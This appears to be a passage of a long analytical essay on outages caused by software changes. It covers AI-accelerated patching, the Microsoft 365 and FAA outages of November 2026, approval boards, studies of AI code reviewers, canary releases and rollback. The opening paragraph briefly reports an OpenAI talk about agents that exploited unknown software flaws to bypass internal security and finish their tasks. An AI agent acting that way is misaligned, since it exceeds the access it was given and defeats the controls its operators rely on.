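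Lorin Hochstein compares an agent on call to the automation that controls an aircraft or a power plant. Such automation must be complex to handle many situations, but that complexity makes it harder to understand when something goes wrong. He also cites an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference about agents that used previously unknown software flaws to get around internal security and finish their work. He argues that engineers can usually predict how a colleague will behave but cannot predict an agent as well, even when the agent is more capable.

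His warning is a forecast, and he gives no example of such an outage. Still, it identifies a difficulty in Tane's plan. A pull request leaves a person in charge, but the service stays down until that person wakes up and approves it. To let the engineer sleep through the incident, the company has to let the agent act alone. Tane's process diagram allows automated fixes as well as pull requests, but he suggests starting by giving an agent read access for one noisy alarm and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

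That trial would show how well the agent diagnoses common faults but little about Hochstein's scenario, because two weeks of one noisy alarm are unlikely to include a fault nobody has seen before. Before a company lets agents make repairs, it could rehearse that scenario by having engineers join an incident late, stop every agent and work out from the logs what the agents had changed.

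## The rush to patch flaws found by AI and the outages of November 2026

AI can also add to the number of changes without writing or deploying any of them. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a patch is a change that fixes it. AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than people used to, which means more patches to deploy. Managers can relax an adoption mandate, but they have much less control over the pressure to patch, because it comes from attackers who have similar tools.

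In October 2026 Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier. Stanciuc (2026) cites these figures from the Wall Street Journal in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes together, so customers don't have eight times as many updates to install. But a larger bundle has more in it that can go wrong, and a customer can't easily leave out the fix that breaks something.

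In October, Bank of America disclosed that 3,000 of its staff and 1,000 newly hired contractors were fixing flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026). Few other companies could afford to put 4,000 people on this work. The bank's figures do not include how many patches these people install or how many fail.

### Why a sensible company might skip the tests

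While a company tests a patch, the flaw stays open. Suppose testing takes five days and cuts the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%. If an outage costs $1 million, testing saves an expected $15,000 per patch. If the chance of a break-in through the flaw is 0.02% a day and a break-in costs $10 million, the five-day delay has an expected cost of $10,000, so the company should test first.

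If attackers get better tools and the daily chance rises to 0.1%, the delay costs $50,000 and the company should install the patch at once. A long testing queue can have the same effect. If each patch waits 20 days, the delay costs $40,000 even at the original risk. Skipping the test is then the right decision for each patch, but a company that installs 100 untested patches a month should expect two outages a month from them, instead of one every two months if it had tested them. These numbers are invented, and few companies know their own.

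Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Extra care may have kept emergency changes safe at British financial firms, but such care is hard to take when hundreds of urgent fixes arrive together.

Steinhauer thinks the disruption is necessary and will pass. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse, and hopes that the number of newly found flaws will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. But stronger models may find flaws that earlier ones missed, and companies are adding new code faster than before, so the number may not fall. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, puts more of the blame on how companies use the tools. He told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". If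 he is right, giving that person better information about what depends on the software could prevent some outages without slowing down patching.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November

Microsoft 365 is an online package that includes email, Teams chat and meetings, and file storage. On Thursday 12 November, many customers lost access to their mailboxes, and other services in the package failed to varying degrees. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report, dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC, late morning on the US east coast, to 16:10 UTC the next day.

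The fault was in gateway servers, which handle connections between users and the service and which Microsoft had updated in July. Drawing on the company's preliminary report, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that under heavy load, tasks inside a Windows process competed for the same lock, which lets only one task at a time use a piece of data. This used up the server's processor and memory. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had load-tested the update mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update passed and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

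According to Microsoft's final report, dated 20 November, three conditions together exposed this latent defect: planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways used by the email service, and North American traffic was at its peak (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

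The preliminary report, published five days earlier, had attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, which took nearly 14% of the gateway's servers out of service. The two descriptions may refer to the same event. The difference matters for classifying the outage, because planned maintenance is a change Microsoft chose to make and an unrelated issue might not be. The final report replaced the earlier one and is the better evidence.

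With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others carried about 16% more traffic. When one stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to the next healthy server, which then had even more to handle and ran into the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. The waiting traffic overwhelmed those that came back, much as Google's restarting programs overloaded their database in June 2025.

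The age of the defect also slowed the repair. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, wrote that the company's normal rollback, staged-release tools and feature flags could not quickly undo a change made several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old Windows code path. Microsoft attributed the outage to the test hardware and the load, not to haste to patch a flaw that AI had found.

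### The FAA ground stop, 13 November

The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, halted takeoffs nationwide after radar and communications became unreliable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes at high altitude. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., ending the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of the cancellations.

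In its first explanation, dated 15 November, the FAA blamed a flood of data from two sites, a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor L3Harris, which owns and operates the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised the FAA's ageing equipment. A modern network should easily handle that rate, at most about 250 a second, so the equipment's age was probably part of the problem. The network settled once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. It found no sign of a cyberattack.

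Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress in early December that technicians had first tried to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and failed. When they returned on 13 November, the router still could not configure itself properly because of an undiscovered fault in the fibre-optic line, and a technician "ultimately forced it through". According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), Bedford said this set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the network. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned.

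The other parties disagree about the cause. L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse. It has asked the manufacturer for a software change. The manufacturer says its router worked as the installer had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a data loop, and that its on-site technicians were not equipped to monitor for problems, according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

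L3Harris and the router's maker could face claims over the failure. Duffy also has something at stake, because he has asked Congress for $50 billion for the FAA, nearly double his earlier request. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including the company's testing before deployment. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had not provided network test logs.

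The accounts differ on why the router malfunctioned, but all of them attribute the outage to the network upgrade, so this was a change-induced outage. None of them involves a security patch or an AI tool. The failed attempt in October was the clearest warning. If the technicians had traced that failure before trying again, they might have found the faulty line while the old equipment was still working.

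### The banks and the NSA

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the days that followed. So did the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, which lost an internal communications system. The link to flaws found by AI is much more direct here, but the evidence is weaker.

The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for such flaws caused that week's outages. According to Stanciuc, the sources said that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems, and a congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through many patches at once. The sources did not explain in detail how this caused outages, but one possibility is that many patches need a restart, and too few machines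 are left to handle the traffic when many restart together.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the NSA outage and the "banking outages" to botched patches, in a statement to Fortune. Unlike the newspaper's unnamed sources, the statement comes from an identifiable office, but it may not be independent evidence. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, and his staff may have heard the same briefings as those sources. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also wrote that a deluge of patches had caused some of the recent outages. His company sells protection against the attacks that the patches are meant to prevent.

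Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published on 18 November, rated the claim about what Congress had heard as misleading. It found that the Sun's report also implied that AI-driven patching had caused the whole wave of outages and that officials had been franker with Congress than with the public, and it rated both of these broader ideas unproven. Crosscheck says that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the report.

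The FAA's testimony has since strengthened the case against a common cause, but a bad patch remains plausible at the banks and the NSA. The banks' motives don't help much in determining what happened. A bank has reason to keep its public explanation vague, but also to tell Congress that AI was to blame, which sounds better than admitting to poor testing.

None of the organisations has called its outage an attack, and administration officials say the outages were not connected. Patching could still explain them, since several organisations hurrying to fix similar flaws could each break something in the same week without sharing any systems. Chance could also explain much of the cluster. British financial firms alone reported about 19 material incidents a week to the FCA in 2019, so three large American banks could have trouble in the same week without any special cause. People probably noticed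 these outages more because they came just after the Microsoft and FAA failures.

### Which outages began with a change

| Outage | What set it off | Was it change-induced? | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Maintenance, shifted traffic and peak load, which exposed a defect from July | Partly: an operational change helped expose it | None in Microsoft's explanation |
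| FAA | Installation of a new router | Yes | None in the official accounts |
| NSA | Botched patches, according to Warner's office and unnamed sources | Unconfirmed | Reported, but disputed |
| Banks | Botched patches, according to the same sources | Unconfirmed | Reported, but disputed |

Microsoft's outage is the hardest to classify. Microsoft blames a combination of peak traffic and taking servers out for maintenance, and only the maintenance was a change to production. An analyst who counts only new releases would find none that day, although an earlier release introduced the defect.

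The two best-documented outages therefore do not support the theory that the rush to patch caused the wave. But they show that old equipment and old defects can make ordinary upgrades dangerous, which is also a reason to worry about patching. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

Lawmakers have responded quickly, and Stanciuc mentions a new House bill prompted by the speed at which AI finds flaws. One possible rule would require advance notice of major upgrades, so that airlines, hospitals or bank customers could prepare. It would probably have helped little in these two cases. L3Harris had upgraded thousands of sites, largely without interrupting service, and would probably not have classed the work on one router in Arkansas as a major upgrade. Microsoft's faulty update was already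 more than three months old. Public notice of security patches could also do harm by showing attackers which systems were still vulnerable. A confidential warning to a regulator or to large customers would avoid most of that risk, but would delay the upgrade while they prepared.

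## Review and approval before release

Advance notice helps customers prepare for a change but does not make it safer. The change's safety depends on the checks a company makes before release. A colleague may review the change, a board or manager outside the team may approve it, and automated tests may run on it. AI gives colleagues more code to review, and may also replace them as reviewers, since a model can read code too.

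### What each check can catch

A peer who knows the system can notice that a change does the wrong thing or will be hard to maintain. But reviewers usually read only the lines that changed, so they easily miss a fault that depends on something elsewhere. To catch the fault behind Google's June 2025 outage, a reviewer would have had to consider what the new code would do with a policy that had an empty field.

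An approval board usually sees a description of the change, not the code, so it has little chance of spotting a wrong setting. It can ask whether two teams plan to work on the same system that night, whether the end of the month is a bad time, and how the team making the change would undo it.

Automated tests run every time and take little effort, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests may repeat its mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts by AI agents to write programs that simulate how materials behave under load. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an unchecked assumption or error. In one case, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used that misreading in both the program and the expected results.

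### Does outside approval make changes safer?

DORA says its 2019 report found that approval by people outside the team, whether a board or a senior manager, slowed delivery. The report found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with lower change failure rates. DORA's explanation is that teams facing a slow approval process release less often and in larger batches, which are riskier. It says its data supported this explanation.

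The evidence on how approval boards affect release speed is stronger than the evidence on how they affect safety. Companies with fragile systems are probably more likely to have boards, and a board that brought a bad failure rate down to the average would appear to have no effect in DORA's surveys. However, the boards in the FCA's review rejected few changes, so they can't have prevented many failures by rejecting changes.

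### Swedbank, April 2022

*Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by the Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes a failure at Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, that happened after staff bypassed the board.

On 28 April 2022 the bank adapted a central system to new EU sanctions, and someone manually set the wrong parameters. Forty-nine important services depended on the system, including mobile and online banking. About 1.7 million deposits stopped, and almost 960,000 customers saw balances that were too low. Around 160,000 could not make payments at the time of the month when most people in Sweden receive their salaries and pay their bills.

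The bank had confirmed the balances by early on 30 April, but the repair delayed 2.1 million payments and credited some cash deposits twice, so some customers spent money they did not have. The bank did not consider all the technical errors fixed until 4 May.

Swedbank's rules required its change advisory board to approve the change because the work fell outside the normal maintenance window, but nobody asked the board. Staff also made the change without a formal request, a risk assessment or a recovery plan. They did not tell the supplier that had built the system, although the supplier had earlier expressed uncertainty about the idea.

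Swedbank argued that its procedures were adequate and normally worked. Finansinspektionen replied that good procedures are not enough if nothing ensures staff follow them. It treated the breach as a single event and fined the bank SEK 850 million (about $85 million). The maximum possible fine was SEK 7.1 billion.

The fine started an argument about whether such controls reduce risk. In *Change Control Doesn't Work*, Long (2023) objected that the regulator punished the bank for breaking its own process without asking whether that process was any good. Long argues that formal approval reduces the risk of undocumented changes, but that a fully documented change can be just as dangerous. He recommends smaller changes, automated controls and monitoring that detects unrecorded changes. He also quotes the book *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), which concluded that outside approval is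 "worse than having no change approval process at all".

The Swedbank case can't settle this, because the board never saw the change. It would probably not have noticed a wrong parameter, but it might well have objected to the date, since the bank's rules required it to consider when customers receive their salaries. It would also have asked for the missing recovery plan. Swedbank conceded that skipping the process had probably slowed its analysis and increased the damage, though this admission also suited the bank, because it implied that the process works when staff follow it. In surveys by Forsgren and her co-authors, however, companies with outside approval took longer to restore service.

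Many regulated firms have a further reason to keep some formal approval. They must separate duties, which means someone other than the author has to approve each change, so that nobody controls it from start to finish. This protects against fraud as well as mistakes. According to DORA, peer review meets the requirement if the development platform records the reviews and approvals. The board could then spend its time on coordinating teams and on decisions that trade speed against business risk.

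It is less clear who counts as the author when an agent writes a change. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves the agent's pull request, one person has controlled both the writing and the approval. Separating those duties would require a second person, as in the sign-off rule that Amazon denies having introduced.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Peer review avoids the delays of a board only while reviewers have time to spare. The simplest model of a queue assumes that changes arrive at random moments and that review times vary randomly. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then:

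*mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)*

Capacity is the number of changes the reviewers can handle per day, and arrivals are the number that come in. The table shows the result for a team with a capacity of 50.

| Arrivals per day | Mean time | Average number waiting or in review |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 day | 9 |
| 48 | 0.5 day | 24 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |

Going from 40 to 48 changes a day is a 20% increase in work, but it makes the mean time five times as long. Changes arrive in bunches, and a team needs idle time to catch up after each bunch. At 50 changes a day, the queue keeps growing. Real reviewers work in parallel and hurry when the queue is long, so the exact times will differ, but delays also rise steeply near full capacity.

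AI can reduce review capacity as well as add arrivals. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. If every round takes the same effort, a team that could review 50 human-written changes a day could review only about 45 AI-written ones. At 40 arrivals a day, its mean time would double to about 0.2 day, and it could not keep up with 48.

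Some large companies seem to be near this point. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, while the amount of code in each change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied were under similar pressure.

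### Waiting, skimming, adding reviewers or reviewing by risk

A team with a full review queue can let changes wait, but this delays urgent fixes and encourages engineers to put more into each pull request.

Reviewers can also skim. If they spend half as long on each change, their capacity rises to 100 changes a day, and the mean time in review at 48 arrivals a day falls from half a day to about 0.02 day. Someone who tracks only review times will think this is an improvement, because the extra faults that reviewers miss appear only later, as incidents.

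*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did occur. Review may be more common at companies, since many require an approval. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones, but they described largely the same checks for both.

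Adding reviewers helps a lot when the existing ones are near capacity. Being able to do ten more reviews a day would cut the mean time at 48 arrivals a day from half a day to less than a tenth of a day. But a useful reviewer has to know the system, and those who do are usually the engineers whose own output has grown.

The remaining option is to review by risk, saving human attention for the changes most likely to do harm. Meta does this with a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without a human reviewer. Certain changes are never eligible, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. For the others, a statistical model estimates the risk of an incident, and a language model has to classify every part of the code change as a safe type of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR has reviewed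 more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

RADAR's changes cause production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of Meta's other changes, and engineers revert them a third as often. But RADAR was built to pick safe changes, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged changes, even before review. Meta could learn more by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing how often engineers later revert those changes and the ones RADAR reviews.

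Risk models also learn from past incidents, so they may underestimate the risk of a new kind of change that looks harmless, such as the caching adjustment that severely disrupted YouTube.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The most encouraging results come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. They asked AI reviewers to examine each change without telling them it contained a bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments for 71.9% of changes, at about $3 per change. A model released about five months earlier did so for 47.7%.

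Human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. Together they would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, but that figure is rough because Yang and colleagues deliberately took half of the bugs from human review comments, which fixed the human score at 50%.

Detection by the same reviewers fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system. Reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes, which is a problem now that AI is making changes larger. In one case every model accepted a faulty condition because the code was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request's description. Coding agents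 write fluent descriptions, so this weakness may matter more for their pull requests.

AI reviewers look much weaker when they have to give a verdict. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon gave ten current models pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Depending on the model, only 4% to 19% of the pairs received the right verdict on both versions.

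AI code reviewers accept fewer wrong patches at higher effort settings, but they still accept many. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that had all passed a standard set of tests, although 55 were wrong. The largest model accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted fewer than 45% at any setting. The sample is small, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches it is debatable whether the original request called for the behaviour that the patch got wrong. Two of the researchers belong to a project that builds AI review into its own software.

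These studies disagree partly because they set different tasks. A reviewer that makes five comments on every change can find many real bugs without being able to tell a good change from a bad one. Cuadron and Gupta also used incorrect code that an agent had already tested and submitted as finished, which leaves out the easy mistakes. This is realistic, since most engineers and agents test their work before asking for review.

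Results also depend on the type of code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Eleven of twelve current models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Reviewing a single module may require less outside context than reviewing a change to a large service.

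A company choosing a review tool should test the candidates on its own past bugs instead of asking engineers whether they like the comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best of the other systems tested, which used older models, found about a third.

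### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

A second reviewer is less useful if it tends to miss the same faults as the author. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and a reviewer misses 20% of faults. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 are faulty and 10 of those get through, or 1% of all changes. If the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the author and therefore misses 60% of them, 30 get through, or 3%. A company that measured the reviewer on other people's code would expect only a third as many faulty changes to get through as actually do.

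Cuadron and Gupta measured this effect. The three strict models, all from OpenAI, accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They were also much less likely to reject their own correct code than other models' correct code. So part of the effect may come from a general preference for code like their own, or from interpreting an ambiguous request the same way when writing and reviewing, rather than from missing particular bugs.

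Using a different model to review a change does not guarantee an independent review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are highly accurate or come from the same developer. If the best available models write and review a change, their mistakes may therefore overlap more than those of two weaker models would.

Whether review helps also depends on the reviewer's ability. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems, and the reviewer could rewrite the draft. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the share of correct solutions rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer broke more working programs than it repaired. Claude's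 reviews of its own drafts made no difference overall.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in documents and code written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the different model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the different model may have helped simply because it was a better reviewer. The study is small and has a single author.

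It is sensible to choose a reviewer at least as capable as the author, preferably from another developer, and to use tests the author did not write. Test results can also be more useful than a rejection alone. Cuadron and Gupta found that naming the failing tests once helped two models repair their code as much as about three rounds of telling them only that it was wrong.

### People as monitors of automation

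Most companies that use AI reviewers still ask a person for the final approval. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people do this job poorly. Even a motivated person, she wrote, cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, yet they must take over when the automation fails, which is when the work is hardest. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to judge whether the machine is doing it correctly.

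Code review now has the same problem. In the example above, a good AI reviewer would stop 40 of the 50 faulty changes, so about 1% of the changes that reach a person would be faulty. Someone who reads 20 a day would see a faulty one about once a week. As AI reviewers improve, faults become rarer and it gets harder for the person to keep looking for them. Engineers who no longer write much code may also become worse at recognising its faults.

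Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that supports this concern. Expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they did not finish sooner. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it had flagged.

Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was impractical. An engineering team could similarly have reviewers read some changes before they see the AI's comments. It could also plant faulty changes in the queue, as airports do when they show security screeners images of fake weapons, and block any that a reviewer approves from being released. The team would then know how many faults its human and AI reviewers miss in its own code, and whether they miss the same ones.

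## Gradual release, automatic rollback and limited permissions

Some faulty changes will get past every reviewer and every test. A company can still limit the damage by releasing each change to a few users first, undoing it quickly if it fails, and restricting what any one person or agent can alter. Engineers have used gradual release and rollback for years and have measured some of the results. There is less evidence for limiting agents' permissions, and it comes mostly from individual failures.

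### The steps of a gradual release

The release tool first installs the new version on part of production, the canary, and leaves the rest, the control group, on the old version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it runs only on a canary that receives 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

The tool then compares the two groups, which it has to measure separately because an overall error rate of 1% could pass for ordinary noise. Comparing the canary with the previous day would be less reliable, since traffic changes with the hour and the day of the week. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes health checks that compare changed machines with unchanged ones for this reason.

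Google suggests using no more than perhaps a dozen measures, and choosing ones that track problems users would notice, such as failed or slow requests. Every extra measure adds a chance of a false alarm. If a team runs 12 independent checks and each wrongly fails 5% of healthy releases, 46% of healthy releases will fail at least one.

The next step is a waiting period, which Meta calls bake time. A crash shows up in seconds, but a memory leak may take hours to cause harm. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, most catastrophic faults appeared within an hour of a release, but one took more than 32 hours to detect.

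If the canary stays healthy, the tool widens the release in stages. Azure's changes went through staging, canary and pilot environments to a lightly used region, then a busier one, then half of the region pairs and finally the other half. Late stages can catch faults that early ones miss. One update to a disk service caused no trouble until it reached a region in southern France, where it exposed a bug in another component. Azure's monitoring system, Gandalf, stopped the release after the fault affected three customer subscriptions. Releasing by region limits damage only if regions can fail separately. Google's June 2025 outage reached all of its regions through replicated data.

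When a check fails, most of Meta's production pipelines automatically return the changed machines to the old version, while others pause and call an engineer. Google's engineers roll back before they investigate, according to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017). People make mistakes when they write code while a service is failing, and Google had often seen a hurried fix, released on top of the faulty version, leave the problem unsolved or make it worse.

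### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose a service normally fails 0.1% of requests and a new version doubles that to 0.2%. Out of 8,000 requests, the old version would fail about 8 and the new one about 16. These numbers vary by chance, so the team needs a threshold. If it stops any release with 13 or more errors, it will catch the doubled error rate about 80% of the time and wrongly stop roughly 5% of healthy releases. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.)

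The table shows how many requests a canary needs to detect other increases from 0.1%, with the same chances of error or better.

| Error rate of the new version | Requests needed | Time at one request a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 1% | about 300 | 5 minutes |
| 0.5% | about 800 | 13 minutes |
| 0.2% | about 8,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 0.15% | about 29,000 | 8 hours |

A canary therefore detects a large rise in errors almost at once, but a slight one very slowly. The figures assume that the control group is big enough to measure its error rate almost exactly. If it is only as big as the canary, each group needs about 18,500 requests to detect a doubling of the error rate. They also assume that errors are independent. In practice, one broken program may send the same failing request hundreds of times, so a real canary usually needs more traffic.

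At one request a second, a team that wants to detect a doubling can make only about ten releases a day, one after another. By contrast, if a service handles 10,000 requests a second, a 1% canary receives 8,000 in 80 seconds. The team still has to wait for slow faults to appear, and Google's automatic system for judging canaries needs at least five minutes of data (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*).

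Rare defects are much harder to find. If one request in 100,000 triggers a defect, the chance that it appears among 8,000 requests is about 8%. Even if it did, a single extra error would not reach the threshold unless it brought down the whole server. The canary would need about 300,000 requests, or three and a half days at one a second, for the defect to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. After a full release, a service with 100 million requests a day would fail about 1,000 of them daily.

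Some defects don't depend on the number of requests, but Google points out that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, as the one in Microsoft's July update did. A canary that runs at night may therefore miss them.

### When agents multiply the releases

If agents help the team in the one-request-a-second example make 30 releases a day instead of ten, each canary gets 48 minutes and about 2,900 requests. Its chance of catching a doubled error rate falls from about 80% to about 50%.

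The team could put three changes into each release and keep the longer canary. But if 5% of changes are faulty, 14% of these releases will contain at least one faulty change. A rollback then usually removes two good changes along with the faulty one, and engineers have to work out which change caused the fault.

It could also send the canary three times as much traffic and reach 8,000 requests in about 45 minutes. A mild fault would harm about as many users as before, because the test still takes 8,000 requests. A severe fault would affect three times as many users in the seconds or minutes before the rollback takes effect, and a fault that develops slowly would have less time to appear.

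The remaining choice is to overlap the canaries, for example by running three at once on different 1% slices of traffic. Google strongly advises against this because overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements and make the state of the system harder to follow in an emergency. Suppose change A overloads a database that every server uses. Change B's canary slows down, but so does its control group, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the problem. Google therefore recommends also checking metrics against absolute limits. Overlapping also leaves combinations of changes untested until they spread widely enough to affect the same traffic, and ten overlapping changes have 45 possible pairs.

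Companies that release constantly often have several changes in progress at once. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day even before coding agents, and about 45% of its server clusters received more than one in a day. When a fault appears, Gandalf ranks the recent releases as possible causes. It gives more weight to releases shortly before the fault, checks whether the faults are concentrated on machines with the new version, and discounts a release if the same fault was already occurring before it.

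Gandalf's ranking can still be wrong. In one case, a faulty update to a background program deleted an important folder, with no immediate effect. Later, a customer's operating-system update failed because it needed the folder, and Gandalf flagged that update instead. If agents add releases around the clock, there will be more possible causes to choose from after every fault.

### What a rollback cannot undo

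Rollback is quick when a recent change caused the problem, but many incidents need another remedy. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers used rollback to mitigate 15.2% of the incidents it examined. The share caused by changes may be higher, since engineers also fixed or switched off faulty settings, and a change made months earlier may be too old to reverse.

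Turning off a feature flag avoids the need for a rollback, but it is also a change, and it can run code that nobody has used before. If the company's flag system updates every server at once, changing a flag can cause a global outage.

Database changes need more planning. Suppose engineers release a program that expects a new column, add the column, and then find a bug in the program. If they restore the old program, it has to work with a database layout that nobody tested it on. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that does nothing new but can handle both layouts, then changing the database, and only then releasing the version that uses the new column. If either version fails, the team can return to the previous one without touching the database.

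Removing a column requires the opposite order. Every running copy of the program must stop using the column before anyone deletes it, and Google had not met this condition before its 2022 payments outage. Hilton adds that a team should wait for version 6 of another team's service before relying on a feature introduced in version 5, so that the feature remains if the other team rolls back one version.

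A rollback cannot recover deleted data, recall an email or refund a charged card. If a faulty program deletes records, restoring the old program stops further deletions, but the records are still gone. To get them back, the company needs a copy of the data, or a delay before deletion becomes final.

### Cloudflare's outages in November and December 2025

Cloudflare already released its software gradually, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers. Its two big outages in late 2025 began with changes that this process did not cover.

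Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, traces the first to a change in database permissions in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). He writes that engineers were gradually introducing the change to make the database safer. It affected a query that built a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection system. The file lists features, the traits a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request came from a person. The query didn't filter by database name, so after the change it returned duplicate rows.

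The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit and crashed the program that handles customers' traffic. Prince says the file doubled, but twice 60 is only 120, so it must have grown more than that.

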